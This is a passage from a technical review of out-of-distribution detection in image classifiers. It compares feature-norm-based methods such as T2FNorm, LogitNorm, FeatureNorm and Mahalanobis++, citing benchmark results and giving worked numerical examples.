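Regmi, Panthi and colleagues, in *T2FNorm*, normalise the feature vector. During training, and when the network predicts a class, they divide $h$ by its norm and multiply it by 10. For detection, they skip the division and multiply the raw $h$ by 10. They compared the average feature norms of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 in three ways:

| Training | Familiar norm | Unfamiliar norm | Ratio | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, energy |
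|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 6.16 | 5.43 | 1.13 | 53.4% | 37.7% |
| LogitNorm | 1.90 | 0.69 | 2.83 | 22.1% | 37.0% |
| T2FNorm | 0.90 | 0.15 | 6.01 | 19.7% | 17.9% |

Accuracy was 94.8% with cross-entropy and 94.9% with T2FNorm. On CIFAR-100, the FPR95 of MSP, averaged over three architectures, fell much less, from 79.4% to 65.1%.

The best evidence that the raw length matters is a test in which Regmi and colleagues normalised T2FNorm's features during detection as well as training. This removed the length but kept the same network and feature directions, and the FPR95 rose from 19.7% to 48.7%. The ordinary network's FPR95 is 53.4%, so most of T2FNorm's advantage depends on the length. Haas, Yolland and Rabus link L2 normalisation to early neural collapse, but this would mainly improve the directions, so it probably accounts for little of the gain.

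The ratio of average norms is a poor guide to how well a detector will do. T2FNorm's ratio is twice LogitNorm's, but its FPR95 with MSP is only 2.4 points lower. The ratio doesn't reflect the spread of the norms, and FPR95 depends on the familiar images with the lowest scores.

Regmi and colleagues attribute the short feature vectors of unfamiliar inputs to missing class features, much as the familiarity hypothesis does. They also interpret the norm of 0.90 for familiar inputs as a sign that the features of those inputs lie close to a sphere of radius 1. But their loss has the same value whether a raw vector has length 0.9 or 9, so it does not favour length 1. The length for familiar inputs more likely reflects the learning rate and weight decay, as in the self-supervised networks.

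### Small logits and the energy score

Regmi and colleagues and Wei and colleagues disagree about whether LogitNorm helps the energy score. On a Wide ResNet-40-2 trained on CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues found that it lowered the FPR95 of energy from 26.8% to 19.1%. Regmi and colleagues found that it raised it from 35.3% to 54.9%. The datasets differ somewhat, but the temperature in the energy score may matter more. With a temperature $T$, energy is

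$$T\log\sum_k e^{z_k/T}.$$

Wei and colleagues set $T$ to 0.1 for the LogitNorm network, whereas Regmi and colleagues used energy as a parameter-free score, which suggests $T = 1$. Suppose there are ten classes, one logit is large, the other nine are equal, and all ten add up to zero. For the average LogitNorm norms of 1.48 and 0.49, the energies are:

| Temperature | Familiar, norm 1.48 | Unfamiliar, norm 0.49 |
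|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | 2.32 |
| 0.1 | 1.40 | 0.47 |

Adding 0.2 to every logit of the unfamiliar image would raise its energy at $T = 1$ to 2.52, making it look more familiar than the familiar image. At $T = 0.1$, its energy would be 0.67, still far below the familiar image's 1.40. With logits this small, energy at $T = 1$ mostly reflects the average logit, and length has little effect. T2FNorm avoids the problem by multiplying the raw features by 10, which lengthens the logits before scoring.

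### Extended logit normalisation

In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that LogitNorm squeezed the features of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 into fewer directions and pulled them towards the origin. When they gave the network only two features so that they could plot them, the features of SVHN images clustered around the origin. They argue that this collapse harms detectors that need more detailed features, such as ReAct, which did worse on a LogitNorm network than on an ordinary one.

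They connect the two norms with a bound on the logit norm,

$$\sigma_{\min}\|h\| - \|b\| \le \|z\| \le \sigma_{\max}\|h\| + \|b\|,$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest singular values of the class weight matrix. The lower bound can't hold for every feature vector with $\sigma_{\min}$ above zero if there are more features than classes, because length at right angles to the class weights doesn't reach the logits. Ding and colleagues did find that the two norms were roughly proportional in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks on four datasets. The relation is therefore an empirical one, and it may fail for inputs that extend outside the directions of the class weights.

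Their loss replaces the divisor $\tau\|z\|$ with the average distance from the feature vector to the decision boundaries, the surfaces where the predicted class $c$ ties with another class:

$$D(h) = \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{i\neq c}\frac{|(w_c-w_i)\cdot h + b_c - b_i|}{\|w_c-w_i\|}.$$

Suppose a classifier has three unit-length class weights at 120 degrees to one another and no biases, and its feature vectors have norm 4. A vector pointing along class 1's weight has logits 4, −2 and −2. It lies 3.46 from each of the boundaries between class 1 and the other classes, so the average distance $D$ is 3.46. A vector halfway between classes 1 and 2 has logits 2, 2 and −4. It lies on one boundary and 3.46 from the other, so $D$ is 1.73. Both logit vectors have norm 4.90, so LogitNorm would divide them by the same number, while the new loss distinguishes the clear case from the ambiguous one.

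Without biases, doubling $h$ doubles both the logits and $D$, so this loss also doesn't depend on the length of the feature vector. Doubling the class weights doubles the logits but leaves $D$ unchanged. The network can therefore learn the scale of its logits, which would explain why the loss needs no temperature.

Ding and colleagues argue that LogitNorm draws features to the origin, where its divisor is smallest, whereas the divisor in their own loss is zero on a 503-dimensional set of points in a ResNet-18 with 512 features and ten classes. The argument is loose, because a smaller divisor doesn't lower the loss if the logits shrink with it. Their measurements are more convincing, since their loss did spread the features over more directions than LogitNorm did. Their loss also allows vectors on which all classes tie to have any length, so it gives no particular reason to expect short vectors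 for unfamiliar inputs.

They compared the three losses on the OpenOOD benchmark, using a ResNet-50 for the full ImageNet, a ResNet-18 for the other datasets and MSP as the score. These are the AUROCs:

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | Extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3% | 78.5% | 79.7% |
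| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.8% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Near | 83.3% | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Far | 90.1% | 93.0% | 93.6% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Near | 76.0% | 74.6% | 76.9% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Far | 85.2% | 91.5% | 93.2% |

This is an independent test of LogitNorm, and it only partly supports the original claim. LogitNorm improved far-OOD detection on all four datasets but worsened near-OOD detection on all except CIFAR-10. Wei and colleagues tested it on six datasets containing textures, house numbers and scenes, which are mostly far from CIFAR's objects.

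Ding and colleagues suggest that near-OOD detection got worse on CIFAR-100 because the classifier's decision boundaries are inaccurate, as its accuracy there is only about 76%. But near-OOD detection also declined slightly on the 200-class ImageNet, where accuracy is about 86%. Another likely reason is that a new class that closely resembles a known one can get long feature vectors whatever the training loss.

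### Finding unknown objects in a scene

Object detectors need to separate objects from background, and familiar classes from new ones. In *Beyond Known Objects*, Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026) apply the negative-aware norm to this task with a system called NAN-SPOT. The system builds on Deformable DETR, a transformer trained on the 80 classes of the COCO photograph collection to propose boxes around objects and label them. NAN-SPOT computes the negative-aware norm of each box's feature vector, which comes from the transformer's last decoder layer.

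They compared the scores of known objects, unknown objects and background using the Wasserstein distance, which is how far, on average, one distribution has to move to match another:

| Score | Background to known | Background to unknown | Unknown to known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class confidence | 0.530 | 0.126 | 0.405 |
| Negative-aware norm | 0.366 | 0.195 | 0.172 |

The Wasserstein distance depends on a score's units, so distances are best compared within each row. In class confidence, unknown objects are close to the background and far from known objects. In the negative-aware norm, they are about halfway between the two. Image classifiers would use the gap between unknown and known objects, but NAN-SPOT uses the gap between unknown objects and the background. Chen and colleagues similarly used the norm to separate people from background, but they trained the network to produce that gap.

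The negative-aware norm also gives high scores to tiny boxes and to boxes along the edges of an image. NAN-SPOT therefore passes the norm to a small classifier, along with the class confidence, the size of the box and two measures of the box's distance from the image edge. The classifier estimates whether a box contains an object of any kind. It trains in minutes on about 400 images labelled with both known and unknown objects.

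On COCO-Open, a test set of 890 images with 1,853 labelled unknown objects, NAN-SPOT found 39.2% of the unknown objects, averaged over several thresholds for how closely the box must fit. Without the negative-aware norm, it found 37.4%, or about 33 fewer objects. Removing class confidence lowered the figure more, to 34.7%, while removing any one of the box measurements lowered it to between 38.3% and 38.9%. The norm had no effect on the detection of known classes.

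The best earlier method in that comparison, PROB, found 37.6%, so NAN-SPOT loses its lead on this measure without the norm. NAN-SPOT also has the advantage of training on labelled unknown objects, whereas many earlier methods have to guess which boxes contain them. On COCO-Mixed, an earlier version of the test set with far fewer labelled unknown objects, a different method did slightly better than NAN-SPOT, at 48.7% against 48.1%.

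## At which layer should the norm be measured?

Most of the detectors described so far measure the feature norm in the last hidden layer. The norm can also be measured at earlier layers, and it can work well at one layer and badly at the next. In the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 of Yu and colleagues, for example, the last block (a small group of convolutional layers) responded strongly to unfamiliar images. One block earlier, the norms of these images were small and much easier to separate from those of familiar images.

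According to Yu and colleagues, overconfidence may cause the filters in the last block to respond strongly to unfamiliar images as well as familiar ones, because cross-entropy favors large feature norms just before the classifier.

### FeatureNorm and NormRatio

A convolutional block outputs a feature map with $M$ channels, each a grid of $W \times H$ numbers. In the last blocks of the ResNet-18 there are 512 channels of 4 × 4. The score, called FeatureNorm, sets negative entries to zero, takes the L2 norm of each channel and averages over the channels:

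$$a_m = \sqrt{\sum_{w,h}\max\big(z_m(w,h),0\big)^2}, \qquad \text{FeatureNorm}(x;B) = \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M a_m,$$

where $z_m$ is channel $m$ of the feature map that block $B$ produces for the image $x$.

Even in the last block, FeatureNorm differs from the norm of the feature vector $h$, because a ResNet obtains $h$ by averaging each channel over its grid. On a 2 × 2 grid, the activations (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both average 1, but their norms are 4 and 2. For the same average, FeatureNorm is therefore higher when a channel responds strongly in one place than when it responds weakly everywhere.

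Choosing a block by its results on unfamiliar images would require having those images in advance. Yu and colleagues instead make substitutes from the training images. They cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid of tiles and shuffle the tiles, which destroys the object but keeps its colours and textures. For each block they compute the NormRatio,

$$R_B = \frac1I\sum_{i=1}^I \frac{\text{FeatureNorm}(x_i;B)}{\text{FeatureNorm}(\hat x_i;B)},$$

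where $\hat x_i$ is the jigsaw made from training image $x_i$ and $I$ is the number of training images. They then use the block with the largest ratio.

Here is the calculation for two images and three blocks, with invented norms:

| Block | Image 1, its jigsaw | Image 2, its jigsaw | Two ratios | NormRatio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5.0, 6.25 | 4.0, 4.0 | 0.8, 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Second to last | 3.0, 1.5 | 2.0, 1.25 | 2.0, 1.6 | 1.8 |
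| Last | 6.0, 5.0 | 4.4, 4.0 | 1.2, 1.1 | 1.15 |

The procedure picks the second-to-last block, although the last block has the largest feature norm for familiar images. Dividing by the jigsaw image's feature norm removes each block's scale, so the blocks can be compared.

But the ratio compares each image with its own jigsaw, while a detector has to compare different images. Suppose two images have norms 10 and 4 in one block, and their jigsaws have norms 5 and 2. The NormRatio is 2, but the jigsaw with norm 5 scores above the image with norm 4, so the AUROC is 75%. In another block, the images have norms 5 and 5.5 and the jigsaws 4 and 4.4. The NormRatio is 1.25, but the AUROC is 100%. A block with a high ratio can therefore be a worse detector than one with a lower ratio if its norms vary a lot between familiar images.

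### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

For CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a VGG-11 for 100 epochs and a Wide ResNet-28-10 for 200, all with a weight decay of 0.0005, and averaged over five runs. The procedure chose the same block in every run. For ImageNet they used already trained networks from PyTorch, a software library, and a single run. The table averages over six unfamiliar datasets for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet:

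| Network | Chosen block | FPR95, FeatureNorm | FPR95, energy | AUROC, FeatureNorm | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Second to last | 25.7% | 29.7% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | Second to last | 13.5% | 28.7% | 97.3% | 92.0% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | Third from last | 39.3% | 46.5% | 91.2% | 91.7% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Second to last | 35.5% | 58.4% | 91.6% | 86.2% |
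| VGG-16, ImageNet | Last | 27.6% | 53.5% | 94.1% | 88.1% |
| MobileNetV3, ImageNet | Last | 35.6% | 61.6% | 90.3% | 87.5% |

FeatureNorm has a lower FPR95 than energy on all six networks, but by a wide margin on only one of the three CIFAR-10 networks. On VGG-11 its AUROC is slightly lower than energy's. The last block was also the best choice on two of the ImageNet networks, so the last block responds strongly to unfamiliar images only in some networks.

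Yu and colleagues then tested whether the last block's norm caused errors in the usual confidence scores. They kept the direction of the last feature vector but replaced its norm with that of the chosen block. The FPR95 of energy fell from 29.7% to 17.6% on the ResNet-18, from 28.7% to 24.0% on the Wide ResNet and from 46.5% to 35.4% on VGG-11. MSP also improved on all three. So a poor norm accounts for part of the errors of logit-based scores. Combining the last layer's direction with an earlier norm also worked better than FeatureNorm alone on the ResNet-18 and VGG-11, but much worse on the Wide ResNet.

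### Image complexity

The averages hide large differences between datasets. For the CIFAR-10 networks, these are the FPR95 values of FeatureNorm, followed by those of energy:

| Unfamiliar images | ResNet-18 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 7.1%, 30.5% | 3.8%, 33.1% | 8.8%, 53.1% |
| Textures | 31.2%, 45.8% | 14.2%, 46.1% | 24.6%, 47.0% |
| Scenes, cropped (LSUN) | 0.1%, 7.2% | 0.3%, 5.9% | 3.4%, 18.5% |
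| Scenes, resized (LSUN) | 27.1%, 23.6% | 8.1%, 22.7% | 71.2%, 53.0% |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 26.0%, 27.1% | 6.0%, 25.1% | 62.8%, 55.4% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 62.5%, 43.7% | 48.7%, 39.1% | 65.3%, 51.7% |

Yu and colleagues explain the pattern by the visual complexity of the images. Shallow blocks detect edges, and deep blocks respond to larger patterns such as objects. House numbers have few edges, so their norms stay low in every block except the last. Resized scenes have many edges, so their norms exceed those of familiar images in shallow blocks and fall only in deeper blocks, which detect no familiar object. A network therefore needs enough deep blocks for the norm to fall, which would explain why the Wide ResNet handles resized scenes well and VGG-11 doesn't. Places365 images are about as complex as CIFAR-10 images, so only their content is unfamiliar, and Places365 is the dataset on which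 FeatureNorm has a worse FPR95 than energy on all three networks.

If this account is right, FeatureNorm succeeds partly because simple images have small feature norms, whether or not they are familiar. Examples from the ImageNet VGG-16 support this, with plain images scoring low and detailed ones scoring high. A detector of this kind would reject a plain photograph of a known object against an empty background. Tack and colleagues' smoothness score, which uses a similar cue, separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN fairly well but hardly from CIFAR-100.

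On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the strongest competitor, energy combined with ReAct, beat FeatureNorm with an FPR95 of 31.4% against 35.5%. Yu and colleagues attribute this to batch normalisation and to how residual blocks add their output to their input. Batch normalisation rescales activations with averages from the training data, which can leave unfamiliar images with large values. If the block's output has passed through ReLU, it is never negative, so adding it can only lengthen the features. Adding the output of a convolution instead allows cancellation. For example, an input of 2 plus a convolution output of −1.5 gives 0.5, but ReLU would turn the −1.5 into 0 and the sum would stay at 2.

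This description doesn't quite fit a standard ResNet block, which applies its last ReLU after the addition. In a preprint of the same paper, Yu and colleagues accurately describe the block as adding the output of batch normalisation itself, but this weakens their argument because that output can be negative.

Their experiment supports the explanation better. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each convolution placed after the normalisation and ReLU, as in the Wide ResNet. The average FPR95 fell from 25.7% to 21.0%. It fell from 62.5% to 49.3% on Places365 but rose from 31.2% to 36.9% on textures. They didn't repeat this with the ResNet-50, so the explanation for ImageNet remains an extrapolation. FeatureNorm's FPR95 is also almost the same on the ResNet-50 as on MobileNetV3, where it beat every competitor. The ResNet-50 result looks like a failure mainly because ReAct works so well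 on that network.

### Are jigsaws a fair stand-in for new classes?

Yu and colleagues argue that the hardest unfamiliar images are those whose content is new, and that jigsaws have this property because they contain no recognisable object. But a jigsaw of a truck has wheels and windows in the wrong places, and its seams add edges that no photograph has, whereas a picture from a new class, such as a bus, usually has its parts in a plausible arrangement. A block that responds weakly to the jigsaw may respond strongly to the bus, so choosing a block with jigsaws could favour blocks that are sensitive to layout over blocks that distinguish similar objects.

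The experiments don't settle this. In the networks Yu and colleagues examined, the block with the largest NormRatio was also the best detector, but none of the six unfamiliar datasets for CIFAR-10 is near-OOD by the OpenOOD benchmark's definition, and they did not test on CIFAR-100. Their plots show that jigsaws have norms similar to those of Places365 and resized LSUN images from block to block, yet detection on Places365 was poor. Similar average norms are therefore not enough to make jigsaws a good guide.

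Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, estimate how much a better choice of layer could achieve. They used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and applied the energy formula to the activations of every layer, instead of only to the logits. This score mostly reflects the largest activations, so it is related to the norm but isn't the same. For each type of unfamiliar data they then picked the best layer with the answers in hand, which no real detector can do:

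| Unfamiliar images | AUROC, energy of the logits | AUROC, best hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 86.4% | 88.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 88.8% | 92.3% |
| Places365 | 89.3% | 92.1% |
| Textures | 89.5% | 93.5% |
| SVHN | 91.8% | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 94.3% | 99.9% |

Even a perfect choice of layer gains only about 2 points on CIFAR-100, compared with almost 7 on SVHN. These gains are also overestimates, because unfamiliar images scored higher than familiar ones in some of the best layers, and Guglielmo and Masana reversed the score there. A detector that assumed unfamiliar images have weak activations would have ranked the images in those layers backwards.

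They found that no single layer was best for all unfamiliar data. Late layers tended to be best for new classes, while early layers also did well on blurred or noisy versions of CIFAR-10. Combining the scores of all layers, without using labels for which inputs were unfamiliar, gave an average AUROC of at most 85.1% on the near-OOD datasets and 89.0% on the far-OOD datasets. The logits alone did better, with 87.6% and 91.2%.

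### Do deeper layers detect better?

Park and colleagues compared layers 5, 9, 13 and 17 in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with and without labels, and found that detection improved with depth. They therefore measured the norm in the last hidden layer, which seems to contradict the advice to avoid the last block.

The two findings could both hold if detection improves through most of the network and then drops at the end. A ResNet-18 has 17 convolutional layers before its final linear layer, so if Park and colleagues numbered them in order, layers 5, 9, 13 and 17 are the ends of its four stages. Their comparison skips the block that ends at layer 15, which Yu and colleagues chose. Kang and colleagues' account, in which the signal of unfamiliar inputs fades from layer to layer, would predict the improvement with depth but not the drop.

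The networks also have different outputs. Park and colleagues used a cosine output on top of extra layers called a projection head, while Yu and colleagues used an ordinary linear classifier. A cosine output doesn't reward long embeddings, so if the last block responds strongly because cross-entropy rewards length, a cosine output should reduce that response.

In an appendix, Park and colleagues compare the norm at the average-pooling layer of a plain ResNet with the norm inside the projection head of a ResNet that has one:

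| Familiar images | Where they measured | AUROC, L1 norm | AUROC, negative-aware norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Average pooling | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Projection head | 92.4% | 94.9% |
| ImageNet | Average pooling | 87.1% | 86.3% |
| ImageNet | Projection head | 58.0% | 92.3% |

The plain norm did worse in the projection head on both datasets, and far worse on ImageNet. The 58.0% that made it look useless on ImageNet was measured in a projection head. At the pooling layer of a ResNet-50 without a head, the norm is a decent detector, and counting the active units doesn't improve it. The networks with and without a head are different, so the layer alone may not explain the whole difference.

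The ImageNet result at the pooling layer can also be roughly compared with FeatureNorm's. Both groups used a ResNet-50 from PyTorch, probably with the same weights, and tested on the same four kinds of unfamiliar images. The L1 norm after the last block had an AUROC of 87.1% and an FPR95 of 44.7%, while FeatureNorm, measured one block earlier, had 91.6% and 35.5%. The two methods also use different formulas, but the result is consistent with the claim that the last block is not the best place to measure.

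The layer also seems to affect which kinds of image a score detects best. On ImageNet with the ResNet-50, FeatureNorm had its lowest FPR95 on textures (20.1%) and did poorly on the scenes in Places (56.8%). The negative-aware norm in the projection head had an FPR95 of 43.5% on textures and 37.2% on Places. This would make sense if features in earlier blocks still reflect how much detail an image contains, while those in the last layers mainly reflect its resemblance to known classes.

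### Other layers in other networks

Researchers were looking for a better layer before these norm-based methods appeared. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019) proposes that one layer of a classifier already separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs well, whatever their classes. On skin images, *A Multi-Scale Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermoscopic Images* (2023) reports that detection performance varied strongly with the layer on four of six unfamiliar datasets.

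Later work on transformers gives less reason to use an earlier layer than the last. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) examined seven types of pretrained vision network, most of them transformers, with ImageNet as the familiar data. They passed each layer's features through the network's own final classification step and used the top probability as the score. Most networks did best at the last layer, and a single earlier layer brought at most small and inconsistent gains.

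Averaging the scores of several layers helped more, at least for CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The method needs no unfamiliar images to choose the layers, because it picks the combination whose scores on familiar images are most concentrated. With one CLIP transformer, the average FPR95 fell from 45.6% to 29.0%. Transformers trained with labels hardly improved. These results are weak evidence about norms, because CLIP's scores use cosine similarity, which ignores length. The final classification step was also trained for the last layer's features, which puts earlier layers at a disadvantage.

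Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, found that the position within a transformer block matters too. They trained linear classifiers on the features of pretrained transformers, and deeper layers did worse mainly when the new images differed from the pretraining data. The activations inside a block's feedforward network gave the best accuracy when the difference was large, and the normalised output of its attention module did when the difference was small. They measured accuracy on new classification tasks, so their ranking of positions may not hold for out-of-distribution detection.

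The exact position also matters for the norm because a standard vision transformer applies layer normalisation just before the final linear layer. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales the entries of each feature vector to mean 0 and variance 1, then multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. With equal gains and no offsets, every image would have the same feature norm after this step. Any norm gap measured there must come from unequal gains or from offsets, which make the length depend on the vector's direction. Before the step, the length can vary freely, so two researchers who both measure "the last layer" of the same transformer can get quite different norm gaps.

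## When do unfamiliar inputs get large feature norms?

The broadest evidence against the usual pattern comes from Müller and Hein, who compared detectors on 44 public ImageNet classifiers, including vision transformers, ConvNeXts, EfficientNets and ResNets. They also plotted feature norms for a range of networks. Unfamiliar photographs from NINCO, a test set cleaned of images that belong to ImageNet's classes, often had longer feature vectors than ImageNet images, both in networks pretrained on larger collections and in networks trained on ImageNet alone. Noise and other synthetic images, such as black or single-colour pictures, had fairly short vectors in most networks.

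A detector that scores by feature norm would therefore reject a black square but tend to accept a photograph of an animal from a new class. The OpenOOD benchmark classifies NINCO as near-OOD, so the images with large norms are of the kind that is already hardest to detect.

Müller and Hein object that the smaller-norm finding rests mostly on simple, over-trained networks. The evidence fits the claim about simple networks fairly well, although the L1 norm was of some use on Huang, Geng and Li's ResNetv2-101, an ImageNet network. The claim about over-training remains a conjecture, because Müller and Hein compared finished networks and didn't train one network for different lengths of time.

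In their own results for SwinV2-B, however, a transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, a large share of NINCO images had comparatively short vectors. Unfamiliar images can have larger norms on average and still include many short vectors if their norms vary widely. Suppose three familiar images have norms 9, 10 and 11, and five unfamiliar ones have norms 5, 6, 14, 15 and 16. The unfamiliar average is higher (11.2 against 10), yet two of the five vectors are shorter than any familiar one. Treating a larger norm as a sign of familiarity gives an AUROC of 40%, and reversing the score raises it only to 60%.

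### How short vectors can pass as familiar

Detectors that measure distance to the training data can also fail on short vectors. The Mahalanobis distance is the standard example. Its user computes the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class, then one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes, which describes how far training features typically stray from their class mean in each direction. The distance from a feature vector $h$ to class $c$ is

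$$d_c(h) = (h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c),$$

and the detector rejects an input if even its nearest class is too far away. The inverse of $\Sigma$ makes a deviation count for less in directions where familiar features vary a lot.

This is a sensible score if the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and all classes have the same covariance. Samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian have nearly constant norm. For example, if the 1,024 features of SwinV2-B had a mean of zero and a variance of 1 in every direction, the norm would be about 32, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Müller and Hein sampled features from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B and found similarly little variation. The norms of the real training features varied far more, both within and between classes, and had heavy tails.

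The origin can be closer to a class's mean than most of the class's own members are. Averaged over the training images, the distance from an image to its own class mean is exactly the number of features, provided $\Sigma$ has an inverse. In a network with 1,024 features, a familiar image therefore lies at a distance of about 1,024, the sum of many small deviations. The origin has no such deviations, and its distance is only $\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$.

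Suppose $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix and every class mean has length 20. Setting the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images puts it at about 1,100. Now take an unfamiliar feature vector of length 30, at right angles to all the class means, and change only its length:

| Scaling factor | Length | Distance to nearest class | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 4,000 | Reject |
| 1 | 30 | 1,300 | Reject |
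| 0.5 | 15 | 625 | Accept |
| 0 | 0 | 400 | Accept |

Müller and Hein ran this experiment on SwinV2-B by scaling the features of the NINCO images and leaving the ImageNet features unchanged. The detector flagged every NINCO image as out-of-distribution when the features were doubled. It accepted all of them when the features were scaled to about half their original length or set to zero. Heavy-tailed norms make the problem worse because classes with long, variable feature vectors enlarge the shared covariance, which shrinks all the distances.

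### What happens when the length is removed

Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its norm before computing the class means, the covariance and the distances. This removes the effect of the original length and makes the features fit the Gaussian assumption better. In SwinV2-B, the mean squared relative difference between the variance of a class and the shared variance fell from 0.26 to 0.12. So before normalisation, a class's variance in a given direction typically differed from the shared value by about half.

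Normalising the features in this way cut the FPR95 of SwinV2-B on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. Over all 44 networks, the average on NINCO fell from 53.8% to 42.9%. Müller and Hein also ran 17 tests with noise and other simple synthetic images, counting a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of the images:

| Network | Accuracy | FPR95 on NINCO, raw | FPR95 on NINCO, normalised | Failed tests, raw | Failed tests, normalised |
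|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B, pretrained | 87.1% | 58.2% | 31.3% | 10 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt-B, pretrained | 86.3% | 48.7% | 28.8% | 4 | 0 |
| DeiT3-B, pretrained | 86.7% | 52.5% | 38.8% | 6 | 3 |
| ViT-B, pretrained with captions (CLIP) | 86.2% | 57.2% | 35.8% | 14 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet only | 84.4% | 64.6% | 50.5% | 16 | 15 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 80.9% | 69.9% | 61.0% | 0 | 1 |
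| ResNet-50, supervised contrastive loss | 78.7% | 98.3% | 59.6% | 17 | 0 |

The last network is probably the ResNet-50 on which Park and colleagues found the plain norm to be little better than chance, since it has the same accuracy and type of training. Its raw Mahalanobis distance is useless, but becomes useful after normalisation.

Small feature norms explain many of the failed tests, since black and noisy images have small norms and normalisation fixes most of the pretrained networks. They can't explain all the failures, because ConvNeXt-B without pretraining still fails 15 tests after normalisation, so its features for unfamiliar images must also point in similar directions to those for familiar images.

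The Mahalanobis results also imply that many NINCO images have ordinary or short feature vectors, at least in SwinV2-B, ConvNeXt and the CLIP transformer. In these networks, a longer vector usually gets a larger distance, which makes it easier to reject. If nearly all NINCO images had very long vectors, the raw distance would detect them well, but it misses about half of them or more.

### Transformers that don't need normalising

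Normalisation lowered the average FPR95 over five unfamiliar datasets in 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions are a base-size and a large ViT trained with *augreg*, a tuned combination of image alterations and regularisation. On NINCO, normalisation raised FPR95 from 31.3% to 35.7% for the base-size ViT and from 24.2% to 28.9% for the large one.

The augreg networks' feature norms vary little, and in the base-size network they are uncorrelated with the Mahalanobis distance. The mean squared difference between that network's class variances and the shared variance is 0.05 both before and after normalisation. Normalisation therefore corrects little, and it discards any information in the norm.

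Architecture can't be the reason, because the feature norms of a second ViT-B, *augreg2*, vary widely. It was fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, but with a different learning rate and different image alterations, and is slightly more accurate (85.1% against 84.5%). Its raw Mahalanobis distance has an FPR95 of 69.8% on NINCO, which normalisation lowers to 45.9%. Changing only the fine-tuning therefore changed the distribution of feature norms and more than doubled the error of a detector that depends on them. Müller and Hein leave open why the augreg recipe has this effect.

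### Scaling an input without limit

Some networks provably produce large feature norms on unfamiliar inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that multiplying nearly any input by a large enough number makes a ReLU network almost completely confident about it.

Because each ReLU unit is either on or off, a network with a finite number of units divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions. Inside each region, the logits are a linear function plus a constant, $z = Vx + a$. If you keep scaling an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on,

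$$z(\alpha x) = \alpha Vx + a.$$

The differences between the logits grow in proportion to $\alpha$, so unless two classes tie for the top, the largest softmax probability goes to 1. The theorem requires that no region's matrix $V$ has two identical rows. Because the final weights are fixed, the logits can grow apart without limit only if the feature norm also grows without limit.

Here is a small network with two inputs, two hidden units and two classes. The features are $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ and $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)$, and the logits are $z_1 = h_1$ and $z_2 = h_2$. A typical member of class 1 is (4, 0). It has features (3, 0), norm 3 and a confidence of 0.95. The input (1, 0.8) resembles neither class, and these are its scaled versions:

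| Scaling factor | Input | Features | Norm | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.8) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | (4, 3.2) | (3, 2.2) | 3.7 | 0.69 |
| 10 | (10, 8) | (9, 7) | 11.4 | 0.88 |
| 50 | (50, 40) | (49, 39) | 62.6 | 0.99995 |

Unscaled, this input lands at the origin, as the theory of small norms predicts, and the output is a tie. Scaled by 4, its feature vector is longer than the familiar input's, but the confidence is still low, so MSP would flag it but the norm would not. Scaled by 50, it would be accepted by both scores.

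Pixel values are limited, so a camera can't produce an input scaled by 50. The theorem also gives no bound on how large a factor a given network needs. Batch normalisation doesn't prevent the effect, because after training it subtracts fixed numbers and divides by fixed numbers, which is still a linear operation. Layer normalisation can keep the output bounded, so the theorem doesn't cover transformers like those that Müller and Hein tested, and the large feature norms of NINCO images in those transformers need another explanation.

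### A few very strong activations

In 2021, Sun, Guo and Li reported that the units in a ResNet-50's last hidden layer had similar average activations on familiar ImageNet images, but that a few units had abnormally high averages on unfamiliar images. A few such units can make a feature vector long. Their finding led to ReAct, which earlier results combined with the energy score and the negative-aware norm.

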